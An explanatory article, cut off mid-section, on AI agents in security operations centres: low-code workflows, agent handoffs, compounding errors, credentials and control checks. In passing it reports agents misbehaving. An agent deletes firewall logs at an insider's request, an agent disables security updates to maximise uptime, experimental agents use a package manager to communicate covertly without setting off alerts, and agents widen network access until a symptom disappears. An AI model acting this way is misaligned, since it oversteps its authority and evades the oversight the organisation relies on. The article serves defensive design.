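# Agentic AI in security operations: low-code orchestration and the risks of letting agents act on systems

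## Security operations and the difference between AI that analyses and AI that acts

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks and respond to them. Much of the work is sorting warnings, because the systems produce more than the staff can read closely. SOCs have long used software to help decide which warnings matter, and since 2025 vendors have also sold them AI agents. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses steps towards a goal and carries them out through tools. In a SOC, those tools can cut a laptop off from the network, disable an employee's account or change a firewall rule. Many teams build these systems by low-code orchestration, which means joining ready-made blocks into a workflow on a screen, with little or no programming.

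When AI only sorts or summarises security warnings, an analyst may notice a mistake before it affects any systems. An agent that can disable accounts could wrongly disable the one that runs payroll, and the company may not find out until employees are due to be paid.

### One alert, from telemetry to closure

Suppose an employee in a finance department opens an invoice that came by email. The document starts PowerShell, a scripting tool that comes with Windows, which downloads a file from an internet address that no machine in the company has contacted before. The laptop's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software records what PowerShell did. EDR software reports suspicious activity on laptops and servers, and can isolate a machine by cutting its network connections.

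That record is telemetry, meaning the logs, alerts and other records that systems produce about their own activity. The company sends it, along with sign-in records and firewall logs, to its security information and event management system (SIEM). *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), a guide from Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, describes how a SIEM compares incoming records with a baseline of ordinary activity and uses rules and filters to pick out what does not fit. Here, the SIEM links the PowerShell record to a sign-in to the same employee's account nine minutes later, from a country where the company has no staff. Either record could be innocent, since administrators run PowerShell all day and employees travel. The SIEM raises an alert because the two together match a rule.

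A SIEM can only analyse the records it receives. The Directorate gives the example of an organisation that collects records from 10 of its 12 Active Directory servers, which manage Windows accounts, and so cannot see events on the other two. Any AI that reads the SIEM's alerts will also miss those events, however good the model is.

An analyst now has to triage the alert, deciding whether it is harmless, needs investigation or shows a real attack. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, describes triage as a preliminary review that verifies whether an incident has occurred and then estimates its severity and urgency. It recommends prioritising incidents by factors such as how critical the machine is, how far the attack has got and how easily the organisation could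 recover, rather than by order of arrival. For the finance laptop, the analyst would want to know whether the IT department sent out a script that afternoon, whether the employee is abroad, and whether the downloaded file ran.

If the file did run and the employee is at her desk, the analyst isolates the laptop through the EDR console and disables the account. These steps are containment, which stops an attack from spreading. Some teams first redirect the attacker to a sandbox, a closed-off environment where they can watch and gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying containment can be dangerous because the attacker may use the time to compromise other systems.

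Next comes remediation, in which the team removes the attacker's access and repairs what the attack changed. The team deletes the malware, looks for anything that would let the attacker back in, resets the password and rebuilds the laptop from a clean copy. Nelson and colleagues divide this work into eradication and recovery. They class disabling breached accounts as eradication, but the categories overlap, because the same action during an attack also contains it. Finally, the team checks the restored systems, declares the incident over using criteria it set beforehand, and writes an after-action report. Response and recovery usually took a day or two when NIST published the previous edition of its guidance in 2012, but recovery now often takes weeks or months.

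Everything up to the end of triage is reading and judging, which leaves the company's systems unchanged. Isolating the laptop is the first step that affects its user.

### Four ways of handling the same alert

A company could hand part of this work to quite different kinds of software.

| | Who chooses the next step | What changes in the world | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier scores the alert | The analyst, working down a ranked queue | The order of the queue | A real attack waits, or a harmless alert takes up an analyst's time |
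| An assistant summarises it | The analyst, with a suggestion in front of her | The text in the case file | The analyst believes a wrong account of events |
| A playbook runs fixed steps | The person who wrote the playbook, perhaps months ago | Whatever the written steps change | The same wrong action each time the trigger fires |
| An agent investigates and acts | The language model, at every turn | Whatever its tools and credentials permit | A wrong action that nobody wrote down in advance |

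A classifier turns the alert into a number or a label, and its designers have to trade missed attacks against false alarms. The Australian Signals Directorate describes both errors for SIEM rules, and a learned score has the same problem. If the rules are too lax, they miss real attacks, and staff who have come to rely on the alerts may not go looking. Rules that are too sensitive, which the Directorate considers the more common imbalance, produce so many false alarms that tired analysts miss the real attack or reach it late. In both cases the laptop stays on the network until a person reads the alert. A wrong score mostly delays the response, though a delay can be harmful when an intruder is inside the network.

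An assistant built on a language model would read the same records and write that a malicious invoice probably led to a stolen password, and that the analyst should isolate the laptop. It can also be wrong while sounding convincing. The research firm Gartner warns in an October 2025 note, reprinted by the vendor Sangfor, that AI tools for SOCs are prone to hallucinations and incorrect assumptions. If the assistant asserts without evidence that the employee is travelling, the analyst may close the case on a real attack. She can check the travel calendar first, but her review protects against this error only if she does.

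A playbook is a fixed sequence of response steps for a known kind of alert. Nelson and colleagues describe playbooks as tasks for people, but security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) platforms run them as software. For this alert, a playbook might check the internet address against a list of known malicious ones, isolate the laptop if it finds a match, revoke the account's credentials and open a ticket. None of these steps requires AI, and most of them act on live systems. The Directorate warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may treat ordinary behaviour as an incident, isolate the systems concerned and disrupt services. It considers these platforms usually unsuitable for organisations without an established SIEM or an experienced security team.

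A reviewer can read a playbook before it runs and list everything it could do. Its weakness is alerts that its author did not foresee. If the attacker registered the address yesterday, it won't be on any list, and the playbook will end without isolating anything. *Agentic SOC explained*, the security vendor Vectra AI's survey of its own market, describes such silent gaps as the characteristic failure of SOAR.

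An agent starts with the alert. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, divides an agent's work into a loop of eight stages. The agent parses the task (perception), fetches relevant information (retrieval), forms a judgement (reasoning) and breaks the goal into sub-tasks (planning). It then picks a tool (action selection), runs it (execution), reads the result (observation) and evaluates its own output (reflection). Simple agents skip some stages, and many agents go through the middle ones repeatedly.

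With the finance laptop, the agent might first query the account's sign-in history and find no earlier sign-in from that country. It then checks the EDR system for what PowerShell did next and finds that the downloaded file ran. That result prompts a query nobody scheduled, for other machines that have contacted the same address. The agent finds two, isolates all three laptops and disables the account. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this widening search with older monitoring, which tests predefined streams of data against fixed thresholds. An agent can extend its attention to related users and machines when a first finding warrants it.

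Suppose instead that the file is harmless. The address belongs to a software supplier whose new tool the IT department began rolling out that morning, and the foreign sign-in was the employee's own, through a service that disguises her location. The agent runs the same sensible query and finds four hundred laptops that have contacted the address. If it is authorised to isolate them all, it may cut off most of the company's machines within minutes. A playbook could do comparable damage, but only if its author had written a step that isolates every machine in contact with a given address, and a reviewer could have found that step.

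An agent is also harder to test in advance, because it may run different queries and reach a different verdict when given the same alert twice. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester quoted by Vectra AI, said that "it's difficult to trust a technology that won't always answer in the same way."

A SOC can combine AI agents with playbooks. In *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence*, a 2026 guide for security leaders, the Australian Signals Directorate foresees AI running several response playbooks in parallel when incidents coincide, while people keep the high-impact decisions. If an agent can act only through playbooks, it chooses which one to run, and the written steps limit what it can do.

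### Authority to change systems

An assistant and an agent could run on the same language model, with the same instructions, and produce the same line of text, such as "isolate this laptop". The assistant's workflow writes that line to a ticket, while the agent's workflow sends it to a connector, a ready-made block that links the workflow to another system, usually with a stored credential. The connector then passes the command to the EDR system. Shahriar and colleagues reflect this difference in their scale of autonomy, which ranks systems by the authority they hold rather than by what the underlying model can do. They point out that an assistant and a fully autonomous agent may differ only in whether a human approves an action before it runs.

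Analytic AI produces a score, label, summary or recommendation that a person or another program may act on. Somebody can turn an analytic system into one that takes actions without changing the AI itself. In a low-code tool, the change can be one extra block after the model's output. A test of the model's accuracy would give the same result before and after this change, so whoever judges the system's safety has to follow the output downstream until it reaches either a person or a credential that allows changes.

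In April 2025, a security label led to an action when Entra ID, Microsoft's service for managing accounts and sign-ins, flagged legitimate users in many organisations as high risk and they were locked out. The published explanations mention no language model. A newly launched function in Entra ID, MACE Credential Revocation, checks whether users' passwords have turned up on the dark web or elsewhere and flags those users as high risk, according to Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts*. The security company SOCRadar reported Microsoft's explanation that it had mistakenly logged short-lived refresh tokens, which keep a user signed in, when it should have logged only data about them. Invalidating those tokens then triggered alerts and lockouts for a small percentage of users. Microsoft said the lockouts occurred within five hours on 20 April,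 although the alerts had begun around the 19th.

Petri's explanation centres on the new function and Microsoft's on the token logging, and the two are not fully consistent. In both, wrongly flagging a user was enough to lock that user out. Restoring access could be simple. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how its author, an administrator, suspected a false positive but reset the password anyway, which unblocked the one account affected in his organisation. Others reported several affected accounts.

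A label can also do harm by preventing an investigation. If a workflow closes every alert that a model labels harmless, the label is in effect an action, because nobody will look at the affected machine again. A wrong label may go unnoticed for much longer than a mistaken isolation, because no machine goes offline and no user complains.

Systems of the opposite kind choose their own steps but change nothing. The investigation agent in Google Cloud's *Announcing new capabilities for enabling defenders and securing AI innovation* gathers context for an alert, analyses command lines and reconstructs which program started which. It then returns a verdict with recommended next steps, so it works as an agent but delivers only analysis. Because it chooses its own steps, it is harder to predict than a playbook, but as long as its credentials only let it read, a wrong verdict does no harm until a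 person or a later block acts on it. A weaker model will be wrong more often, but the quality of the model does not determine how much damage a wrong verdict can do.

### The Five Eyes agencies' definition

In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued joint guidance on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

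Under one definition, an agentic AI system is one or more agents that rely on an AI model, such as a language model, to "interpret and reason about the state of the world, make decisions and take actions". Generative AI, by contrast, makes content for people to use or act on. The definition does not separate actions that only read data from actions that change something. Running a search is an action, so Google's investigation agent would probably qualify as agentic, as would an agent that disables accounts.

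The agencies sort the risks into five families:

- Privilege: an agent with more access than its task needs passes that access on to anyone who compromises or manipulates it.
- Design and configuration: insecure choices at set-up, such as checking permissions only once at start-up, leave openings for attackers.
- Behaviour: an agent may reach its goal in a way that nobody intended, for instance by disabling security updates to maximise uptime, or an attacker may steer it.
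- Structure: agents and tools depend on one another, so one error or compromise can spread through the whole system.
- Accountability: opaque reasoning, long chains of delegation and fragmented logs make it hard to establish what caused an action.

The families of risk overlap. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a company gives its software-patching agent broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them. The agencies classify this as a behaviour risk, but it is at least as much a privilege risk, because the agent's permissions let it delete the logs for someone outside the privileged IT group.

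Their general advice is to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with using it for containment. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide for defenders is slightly less restrictive. It recommends human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions, and would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, approved in advance and reversible. Isolating a single laptop changes the state of a system and is usually reversible, so the two rules conflict unless approval in advance counts as human approval. A SOC that follows the guide has to decide whether it does.

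Few of the defensive agents that Shahriar and colleagues reviewed run from start to finish without human approval, and those that can act mostly do so on low-risk tasks such as alert handling. The reviewers attribute this to deliberate caution about explainability and operational risk rather than a lack of capability. Their evidence comes from research papers, though, so it may not reflect what companies have deployed.

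### The term "agentic SOC"

In *The dawn of agentic AI in security operations*, a Google Cloud blog post of 28 April, Chakravarty and Ganti (2025) used "agentic SOC" for a set of connected agents that carry out security work for defenders. Vectra AI found no earlier datable use, but Americans had begun searching for the phrase in March, so Google may not have coined it. The post contrasts assistive AI, which helps an analyst to act, with agentic AI, which pursues goals independently while analysts stay in the loop. Some of its nine proposed roles involve reading data, and others involve changing systems. The triage agent gives a verdict on an alert, while the response agent would fix problems through hundreds of integrations, for example by isolating machines. Much of this was a plan. According to Vectra AI, the trial described in Google's documentation in August 2026 provided one agent,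 for triage and investigation.

Vectra AI counted six analyst firms using five labels for AI in security operations, and it collected eleven vendor definitions that disagree on whether the system is autonomous. Even a single label, such as Gartner's "AI SOC agents", can cover different things. Vectra AI reads Gartner as reserving the label for systems that act autonomously, but in the note that Sangfor reprints, Gartner includes incident summaries and chatbots among the uses, along with products that send commands to outside systems. Gartner also observes there that some vendors aim to automate entire workflows and others to support existing staff.

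Vendors disagree about what counts as an agent, partly for commercial reasons. ITPro reported Gartner's complaint that vendors were "agent washing", or relabelling existing assistants, chatbots and older automation as agents. Gartner estimated that about 130 products were really agentic, though thousands of vendors claimed to offer them. Those figures cover all agentic AI, not only security. Even scrupulous vendors could disagree, since "agent" may refer to how a product investigates or to what it can change, and some products meet only one of those definitions. A buyer can check what a product is able to do by asking for the list of commands its credentials permit.

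## Chaining agents in a low-code workflow

In a low-code tool, an agent is one block in a larger workflow. What a chain of agents can do depends on the whole diagram and each block's settings.

### The parts of a workflow

Suppose somebody signs in to the account of a finance employee, L. Hansen, at 14:02 from a network the account has never used. At 14:11 her laptop contacts an internet domain unknown to the company. The SIEM links the two records and raises an alert. A workflow with three agents handles the alert. One agent triages it, one investigates and one responds.

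The run begins with a trigger, a block that waits for an event and passes on its details as named fields. Here the fields are the account, the laptop, the domain and the two times. Connectors can add more fields, for instance by looking up Hansen's job in the staff directory. Azure Logic Apps, Microsoft's low-code workflow service, has more than 1,400 connectors, according to the company's *Workflows that work with AI agents and models in Azure Logic Apps*.

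An agent block comes next. According to Microsoft's *Agents*, the documentation for a related product called Azure Logic Apps Automation, the model only picks the tools, and the platform runs them and returns the results. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the loop reaches its limit. Each tool consists of ordinary workflow actions, and the builder chooses which values the model may fill in. For example, a tool that isolates a laptop could take the laptop's identifier from the trigger, so that the model decides only whether to use the tool and cannot name another machine by mistake.

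A condition reads one of the agent's output fields and picks a branch. If the triage verdict is "suspicious", the case goes to the investigation agent, and if it is "harmless", the workflow closes the case. Later blocks can read the outputs of earlier ones by name, and these outputs form the shared state of the run. The agent also has a history of its exchanges with the model. Microsoft caps this history at a set number of messages or tokens (the fragments of text that models process). An approval block pauses the run until a person answers. An action block sends a command to another system through a connector.

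The data an agent block emits depends on its settings. In Tines, a workflow platform for security and IT teams, an agent without tools emits only the model's output. If the builder attaches tools, the agent also emits the steps it took and the inputs and output of each tool call, according to Tines' *AI Agent*. Tines' *Practical considerations* explains that the builder can also add an output schema, a template for the fields the answer must contain, and the platform checks each answer against it. The check covers only structure, so an answer with the wrong employee's name in the account field still passes.

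Status fields can also mislead a builder. ServiceNow's *Use an AI agent action* describes an agent block that returns "success" when the agent runs and "failure" when it doesn't. A condition that tests for "success" would therefore let through incorrect verdicts as well as correct ones.

### Three handoffs in the finance case

The messages below are invented, but a builder could set them up on any of these platforms.

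The triage agent looks up the sign-in and the domain. The sign-in came through a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location and that both attackers and travelling employees use. Somebody approved the sign-in on Hansen's phone. The domain does not appear in the SIEM, though the search went back only 30 days. The agent passes this to the investigation agent:

```
{
  "case": 4471,
  "account": "l.hansen",
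  "laptop": "FIN-LT-27",
  "verdict": "suspicious",
  "domain_first_seen": "today",
  "reason": "New network, then contact with unknown domain"
}
```

The message has no field for the VPN or the phone approval, both of which allow for an innocent explanation. "No match in 30 days" has become "first seen today", and the investigation agent will probably not search further back unless its instructions require it.

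The investigation agent retrieves Hansen's sign-in history and the laptop's EDR records. The EDR has nothing from 14:05 to 14:20, so the agent cannot tell which program contacted the domain. The sign-in history is long, and Tines by default truncates any tool output above 50,000 tokens before the model sees it. If the cut removes the sign-ins from March, when Hansen used the same VPN on a work trip, the agent will find no earlier use of it. It sends the response agent this:

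```
{
  "case": 4471,
  "account": "l.hansen",
  "laptop": "FIN-LT-27",
  "finding": "Account taken over, malware on laptop",
  "confidence": 0.9,
  "advice": ["disable account", "isolate laptop"]
}
```

The malware is a guess based on the timing of two events, but the response agent receives it as a finding. The confidence score does not help, because it merges two kinds of doubt. ROOST's *How to Deploy AI Agents for Safety*, a guide from a developer of open-source online safety tools, separates doubt about whether the evidence is complete and consistent from doubt about the model's reasoning and interpretation. The agent may be fairly sure of its reading of the records it has, but 15 minutes of records are missing, including the minute when the laptop contacted the domain. A separate field for missing evidence would have alerted the response agent to this gap.

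The response agent picks the tool that disables accounts, and the builder has put an approval block in front of it. In the workflow tool n8n, the run pauses while a reviewer looks at the tool's name and the parameters the AI chose, as n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* describes. Unless the builder adds more to the message, the reviewer sees roughly this:

```
{
  "tool": "disable_account",
  "parameters": {"account": "l.hansen"}
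}
```

The reviewer does not learn about the VPN, the missing records, or the fact that Hansen has to release the payroll at 17:00, which no agent looked up. If she refuses, n8n cancels the action and informs the agent, and the builder has to specify in the agent's instructions how it should respond. The approval applies only to the tools that the builder connected to it, so an agent that may not disable the account might isolate the laptop instead.

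It makes sense to keep these messages short because later blocks need predictable fields. The documentation for Tracecat, an open-source security automation platform, advises builders to limit the output schema to the final answer and leave out intermediate tool steps. Builders can follow that advice and still preserve the agent's doubts by adding a field for evidence it could not obtain and a link to the full record of its steps.

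### Who chooses the next agent

In the finance workflow, each agent chooses its own steps inside its block, but the diagram determines which block comes next. A reviewer can therefore trace every route from the alert to a command. But if the investigation agent finds a second suspicious account, it cannot send that account back for triage unless the builder drew an arrow for that route.

A coordinating agent is more flexible, because it reads the case and delegates parts of it to other agents. Slack's security engineers moved to this design after starting with a single prompt, according to ZenML's *AI Agent System for Automated Security Investigation and Alert Triage* (2025). Their system has a director, domain experts and a critic, which exchange structured outputs. Some agents gather large amounts of data and pass findings up to agents that make decisions, so Slack can use different models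 at different levels. In the finance case, a coordinator could have the sign-in history checked again, or skip the malware search once the sign-in proved legitimate. It could also skip a search that the case needed, and the agents below it might never detect the omission.

Builders can also let agents pass control to one another. Microsoft's *Hand off tasks to specialized agent loops but keep chat continuity* describes a preview feature that gives an agent handoff tools alongside its ordinary ones. When the agent calls a handoff tool, another agent takes over the conversation, with its context, and may later hand it back. This loses fewer facts than passing a short message, but the next agent also receives any mistakes made so far. The number of possible handoffs grows quickly, from six among three agents that can all call one another to 20 among five, and a case can go back and forth between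 the same two agents. Builders can limit which handoffs are allowed. In Microsoft's customer service example, the refund and sales agents can hand control only to the agent that greeted the customer.

Microsoft lets builders place several agents in sequence in a Logic Apps workflow, but doesn't let them add one agent inline as another's tool. n8n lets one agent use another as a tool, and approval steps inside the second agent still work.

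Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the software around the model got more attention than the model itself at the security conference Black Hat USA in August 2026. Vendors call this software a harness, and it is meant to keep the model to its instructions. Agents can evidently communicate through channels that nobody planned. In the most discussed session, OpenAI described how experimental agents had used a package manager, a store for software components, as a message board to help one another without setting off any alerts.

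Roblox (2026), the games company, announced a Black Hat talk on two systems that put agents inside a defined structure. Its AI Detection Engineer writes detection rules in five stages: research, gap analysis, rule engineering, adversarial review and validation on a live system. Trust boundaries and network isolation separate parts of the pipeline. The second system, Threat Hunter Graph, searches live SIEM data for signs of intruders. It is a state machine, a program with a set of stages and rules for moving between them. It plans a hunt, runs it, changes direction and judges the result without a person, but only within those stages and rules.

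The finance workflow could use the same approach. Its stages would be triage, investigation and response, and the response agent could send a case back for more investigation only once. Both Roblox systems write rules or search records, so their mistakes should usually do less immediate damage than wrongly disabling an account. A workflow that disables accounts has a stronger need for a fixed order or a state machine, because someone can then check every route that ends in a command. A coordinator that freely chooses which agent runs next is easier to justify when all the agents have read-only access.

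### Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Agents from different makers need a common way to use tools and to send one another work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects a model to tools. A company puts an MCP server in front of a system such as its SIEM, and the server publishes a list of tools, describing each one and the inputs it takes. The agent platform gives this list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the platform calls the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. In Google Cloud's reference design for SOC agents, the agents reach Google's SIEM through an MCP server.

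Any agent that uses MCP can use the same server, so a company that replaces its SIEM can adapt the server without changing the agents. However, the builder needs to check what else the server offers. In Tines, all the tools that a connected server exposes appear next to the ones the builder configured, so a server connected to look up laptops may also include a tool for isolating them.

Agent2Agent (A2A) carries tasks from one agent to another. Google released it as open source in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations*. The article shows a sample message from a triage agent to an agent that writes detection rules. The message includes the sender, the receiver, the task, a deadline and a trace number that stays with the case through every later step.

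The sample message contains references to the evidence instead of copies, and the receiving agent looks them up through MCP when it needs them. In the finance case, a reference to the sign-in record would give the investigation agent a source besides the triage agent's summary, though it would still have to open the record to find the VPN and the phone approval.

Forrester's *MCP Doesn’t Stand For “Many Critical Problems”* warns that some security professionals mistake MCP and A2A for a policy engine or a control plane, when they only let agents work together. Neither protocol determines whether an action is allowed, so an agent can send a valid A2A message requesting that the wrong laptop be isolated.

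MCP appears to be further along in use than A2A. Lester Thomas, head of new technologies at Vodafone, told the telecoms industry association TM Forum that his company had MCP servers "live in production, doing real work". TM Forum's *How telcos are building safe environments for AI agents* reports that Vodafone was using A2A to develop a system with several agents. Thomas also said that small agents with a narrow task worked better than large ones. Microsoft similarly recommends giving an agent fewer than 10 tools because large sets confuse the model.

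### How errors accumulate along a chain

Say that the finance workflow makes five judgements: whether the alert is suspicious, which records to fetch, what they mean, which response fits and which account or machine to apply it to. Suppose each is right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent and nothing corrects them, the share of cases with no error is

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859

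or about 86%. Out of 1,000 alerts, 141 would contain at least one error. With ten steps, only 74% of cases would be free of error. To get five steps up to 95%, each would have to be right about 99% of the time. Some of these errors would be harmless, such as an unnecessary query, so 14% is not the rate of wrong containment.

The errors are unlikely to be independent. If all three agents run on the same model, they may all misread a VPN sign-in the same way. If they all rely on the same truncated history, a better model won't help much. Shared causes like these make errors cluster on the same alerts. In the extreme, all five steps fail on the same 3% of alerts, and the other 97% have no errors. If no two errors fall on the same alert, 85% of alerts have none. So for steps that are each right 97% of the time, the 86% figure, which assumes independence, is close to the worst possible.

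Clustering therefore improves the overall count, but it makes agreement between agents less informative. An analyst told that three agents judged Hansen's account compromised may treat this as three independent opinions, although all three agents relied on the same incomplete list of sign-ins.

A checking step is also weaker if the checker runs on the same model and reads the same summary as the agent it checks. If a checker catches 80% of the 141 faulty cases, 28 get through. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the sound cases, analysts get 43 needless reviews on top of 113 useful ones, which may be acceptable. But if the checker shares the agent's model and summary and catches only 20%, 113 faulty cases get through, and the case file records that each one passed a check.

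A checker is most useful when it can look at something the earlier agents did not. In what Microsoft calls the evaluator-optimizer pattern, one agent evaluates another's output and sends it back for improvement. This can catch errors visible in the text, such as a malware finding that cites no record of a program running, but not errors that only show up in a record neither agent retrieved. A connector that uses no AI and looks up the owner of FIN-LT-27 in the company's inventory would catch a wrong target, whichever model chose it.

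### A deployment in a 5G core network

In the InfoQ article, Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the telecoms company Orange, describes a chain built around such a check. The system protects a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network. Engineers define its agents and rules in code rather than in a low-code tool, which makes it a useful comparison.

An Isolation Forest, an older kind of machine learning model, scores the incoming telemetry for how unusual it is before any language model runs. Only samples above a threshold go to the agents, which keeps costs and delays down. The triage agent classifies these samples using network information that a context agent fetches. If the pattern is new, the triage agent asks one agent to write a detection rule while another proposes a containment action. Both proposals go to a reviewer agent, and no agent may deploy a rule, contain anything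 or change a firewall without the reviewer's approval. The reviewer can let the action run, reject it or send it to an analyst with the agents' full reasoning.

Berroubache's main advice is to keep the safety rules out of the reviewer's prompt. The reviewer calls a policy engine, a program that applies written rules and gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same input. In the published example, a containment action runs automatically only if it meets four conditions:

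- It could affect at most 0.2% of customer traffic.
- The proposing agent's confidence is at least 0.9.
- The action is reversible.
- The target is not on a list of sensitive network elements.

A second program, Kyverno, checks the resulting configuration before it reaches the cluster. One of its rules rejects network settings that allow traffic from any source. Berroubache includes this rule because agents trying to fix a connection problem often widen access until the symptom disappears.

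The policy engine is predictable, but it relies on the proposing agent's estimates of its own confidence and of how much traffic the action could affect. If the agent underestimates the traffic, the engine will apply the 0.2% limit to the wrong number. The check would be stronger if the reviewer estimated the traffic from the network's topology data. The reviewer already sets the field that records whether it has validated a configuration change, because an agent should not be able to mark its own change as safe.

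InfoQ also presents the rules inconsistently. In the text, an action that exceeds the traffic limit goes to an analyst, but the example policy rejects it automatically. During a real attack, an automatic rejection might prevent a necessary containment without anyone having considered it. The initial filter carries a similar risk, since the system summarises and drops whatever scores below the threshold, and no later agent can correct a mistake made there.

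Berroubache reports that incident detection and response times both fell by about 40%. The agents generated more than 80 detection rules, and the human work per rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. These are his own figures, from an internal evaluation against the operator's previous system. The article gives the number of monitored network functions as 10 to 20 in one place and 15 to 20 in another. More importantly, his results measure speed and output, not wrong containments or missed attacks, so they are not evidence that the chain makes fewer errors than the analysts did.

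It is also unclear how widely the system is deployed. InfoQ presents it as a production system, but *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI*, a June 2026 post by Berroubache for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), describes a platform, apparently the same one, that is in active development and being rolled out.

With hindsight, Berroubache would build the reviewer first and add an auditor that checks afterwards whether each action had the expected effect. He underestimated how hard it would be to write useful limits on blast radius, which took several rounds with the SOC team. He thinks an operator with no engineers to own the safety policy should not use the design, because it would be unsafe however good the rest was.

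### What low-code offers and what it hides

Many SOCs have no such engineers, and this is the best argument for low-code tools. An analyst who knows what a suspicious sign-in looks like can build the workflow herself, without explaining it to a programmer first. Building one can also be quick. Tenable's *Agentic AI for cyber defenders* (2026) describes an event alongside Black Hat where security practitioners built open-source agents in two days, mostly for routine tasks such as reconciling lists of equipment. Tenable, a security vendor, hosted the event, and two days is hardly enough time to find out how often an agent is wrong.

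The diagram also lets a manager who cannot program see whether an approval block comes before the block that disables accounts. After a run, the history in Microsoft's product shows every tool call with its arguments and results, which helps to establish why an agent acted. However, if the agent runs in Foundry, Microsoft's separate agent service, the history shows only a single call and the final output.

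The workflow diagram leaves out much of what determines the outcome. A connector's stored credential may permit far more than the block's label suggests. Tines' *Tools for the AI Agent action* recommends turning off the default truncation when an agent needs the complete output, but the builder has to know that the setting exists. If a builder attaches no tools and names no model, Tines uses the organisation's default fast model. An administrator can change that default, so the triage agent's model could change without anyone opening the workflow. Builders can also set a usage limit that disables an agent once it has consumed too many tokens. This protects the budget, but a flood of alerts could switch off triage just when the SOC needs it.

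Changing an agent in a low-code workflow is easy, but testing the effect is hard. Microsoft notes that changing an agent's model is only a configuration change and does not affect the rest of the workflow. The workflow diagram stays the same, but a new model may classify more sign-ins as suspicious, and the same condition block will then send more cases towards containment. Even a careful team may struggle to measure the difference. Joshua Saxe, in *Lessons Learned in Building Agents for Cyber Defense*, points out that builders of malware classifiers could use a validation set, a collection of test cases, to learn whether a change helped, but he argues that this method does not work for an agent that spends an hour on each investigation.

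CNCF describes how Orange's engineers change prompts, tool lists and policies through pull requests, so a colleague reviews each change before it goes live and the team can reverse it. Low-code tools can allow this too. With change control in Tines, builders edit a draft and then merge it into the live workflow. But if an agent uses another workflow as a tool, that workflow has separate change control, so somebody could add a step to it that disables accounts without the change appearing in a review of the agent's workflow. Builders can avoid this by creating the tool inside the agent's workflow, where one review covers both. This seems sensible for any tool that changes a system.

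Tines' documentation also includes a sample remediation agent, whose tasks may include disabling accounts, isolating machines and resetting credentials. Its prompt tells it never to deviate from the steps it receives and to ask for clarification if they seem harmful. Berroubache advises against putting such limits in a prompt. A low-code builder can set better limits without writing code. In the finance workflow, a condition block before the action could compare the account in the command with the account in the original alert, and send the case to an analyst if they differ or if the account belongs to someone who releases the payroll.

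## Giving agents identities and permissions

A condition block only stops commands that pass through it. The EDR system accepts or rejects a command based on the credential sent with it, and a workflow diagram rarely shows where that credential came from. An agent's identity is the account under which other systems recognise it, and its permissions are what those systems let that account do.

### Where an agent's power comes from

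The builder of the finance workflow can connect the response agent to the EDR system in several ways. One is through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, uses a service account when an automation rule starts a playbook. According to Microsoft's documentation, someone with owner rights must first give this account access to the resource group (a container for related cloud resources) that holds the playbook.

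The builder could instead sign in to the connector with her own account. The platform then stores an access token, which proves that she signed in, and uses it for later runs so that she doesn't have to sign in again. According to Microsoft, all the playbooks in a resource group can reuse a stored connection to Sentinel, so a colleague could build a new playbook that uses her sign-in.

When an agent runs on its author's credentials, everyone who uses it acts with the author's permissions. Microsoft (2026) lists this among ten misconfigurations it finds in real deployments of Copilot Studio, its low-code tool for building agents. By default, new tools in Copilot Studio use the credentials of the person using the agent. Authors who switch to their own credentials get a warning, and administrators can remove the option to switch.

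A chatbot is safest when it uses the rights of whoever triggers it, because it then can't do anything for users that they couldn't do themselves. This doesn't work for the finance workflow, because a SIEM alert starts it, possibly when nobody is there to sign in. Microsoft warns that scheduled and autonomous agents fail for this reason when administrators forbid authors' credentials in Copilot Studio. The builder must therefore use either a person's account or an identity that belongs to the agent.

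Some products restrict that choice. In Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI product for security teams, an agent either gets its own identity or runs on an existing user's account and inherits that user's access. According to Microsoft's documentation, only agents that Microsoft built can get their own identity. A company that adds another maker's agent has to run it on a user account, although it could create one for the purpose.

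### How permissions add up along a chain

Suppose the builder of a workflow signs in to the EDR connector with her own account, which can isolate any machine, including servers. Her manager approves the workflow, expecting it to isolate only laptops. A junior analyst is allowed to start the workflow by hand but not to isolate machines himself. If he starts it on a case that names the payroll server, the response agent can isolate that server through the builder's account.

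None of the three intended this. The builder wanted to save an hour of setup, the manager was thinking of laptops, and whoever let the analyst start the workflow assumed an approved workflow was harmless. A run can do whatever any credential in it allows, so a reviewer has to consider the credentials of all the blocks together, including those inside tools and nested workflows.

Permissions can also grow after the review. Once Sentinel's service account has access to a resource group, any automation rule can run any playbook in that group. An administrator might grant the access for a playbook that opens tickets. If a colleague later adds an account-disabling playbook to the group, any automation rule can run it without anyone approving a new grant. Keeping playbooks that change systems in a separate group would avoid this.

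### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with less access induces to use its greater access on their behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the problem with an agent that handles purchasing:

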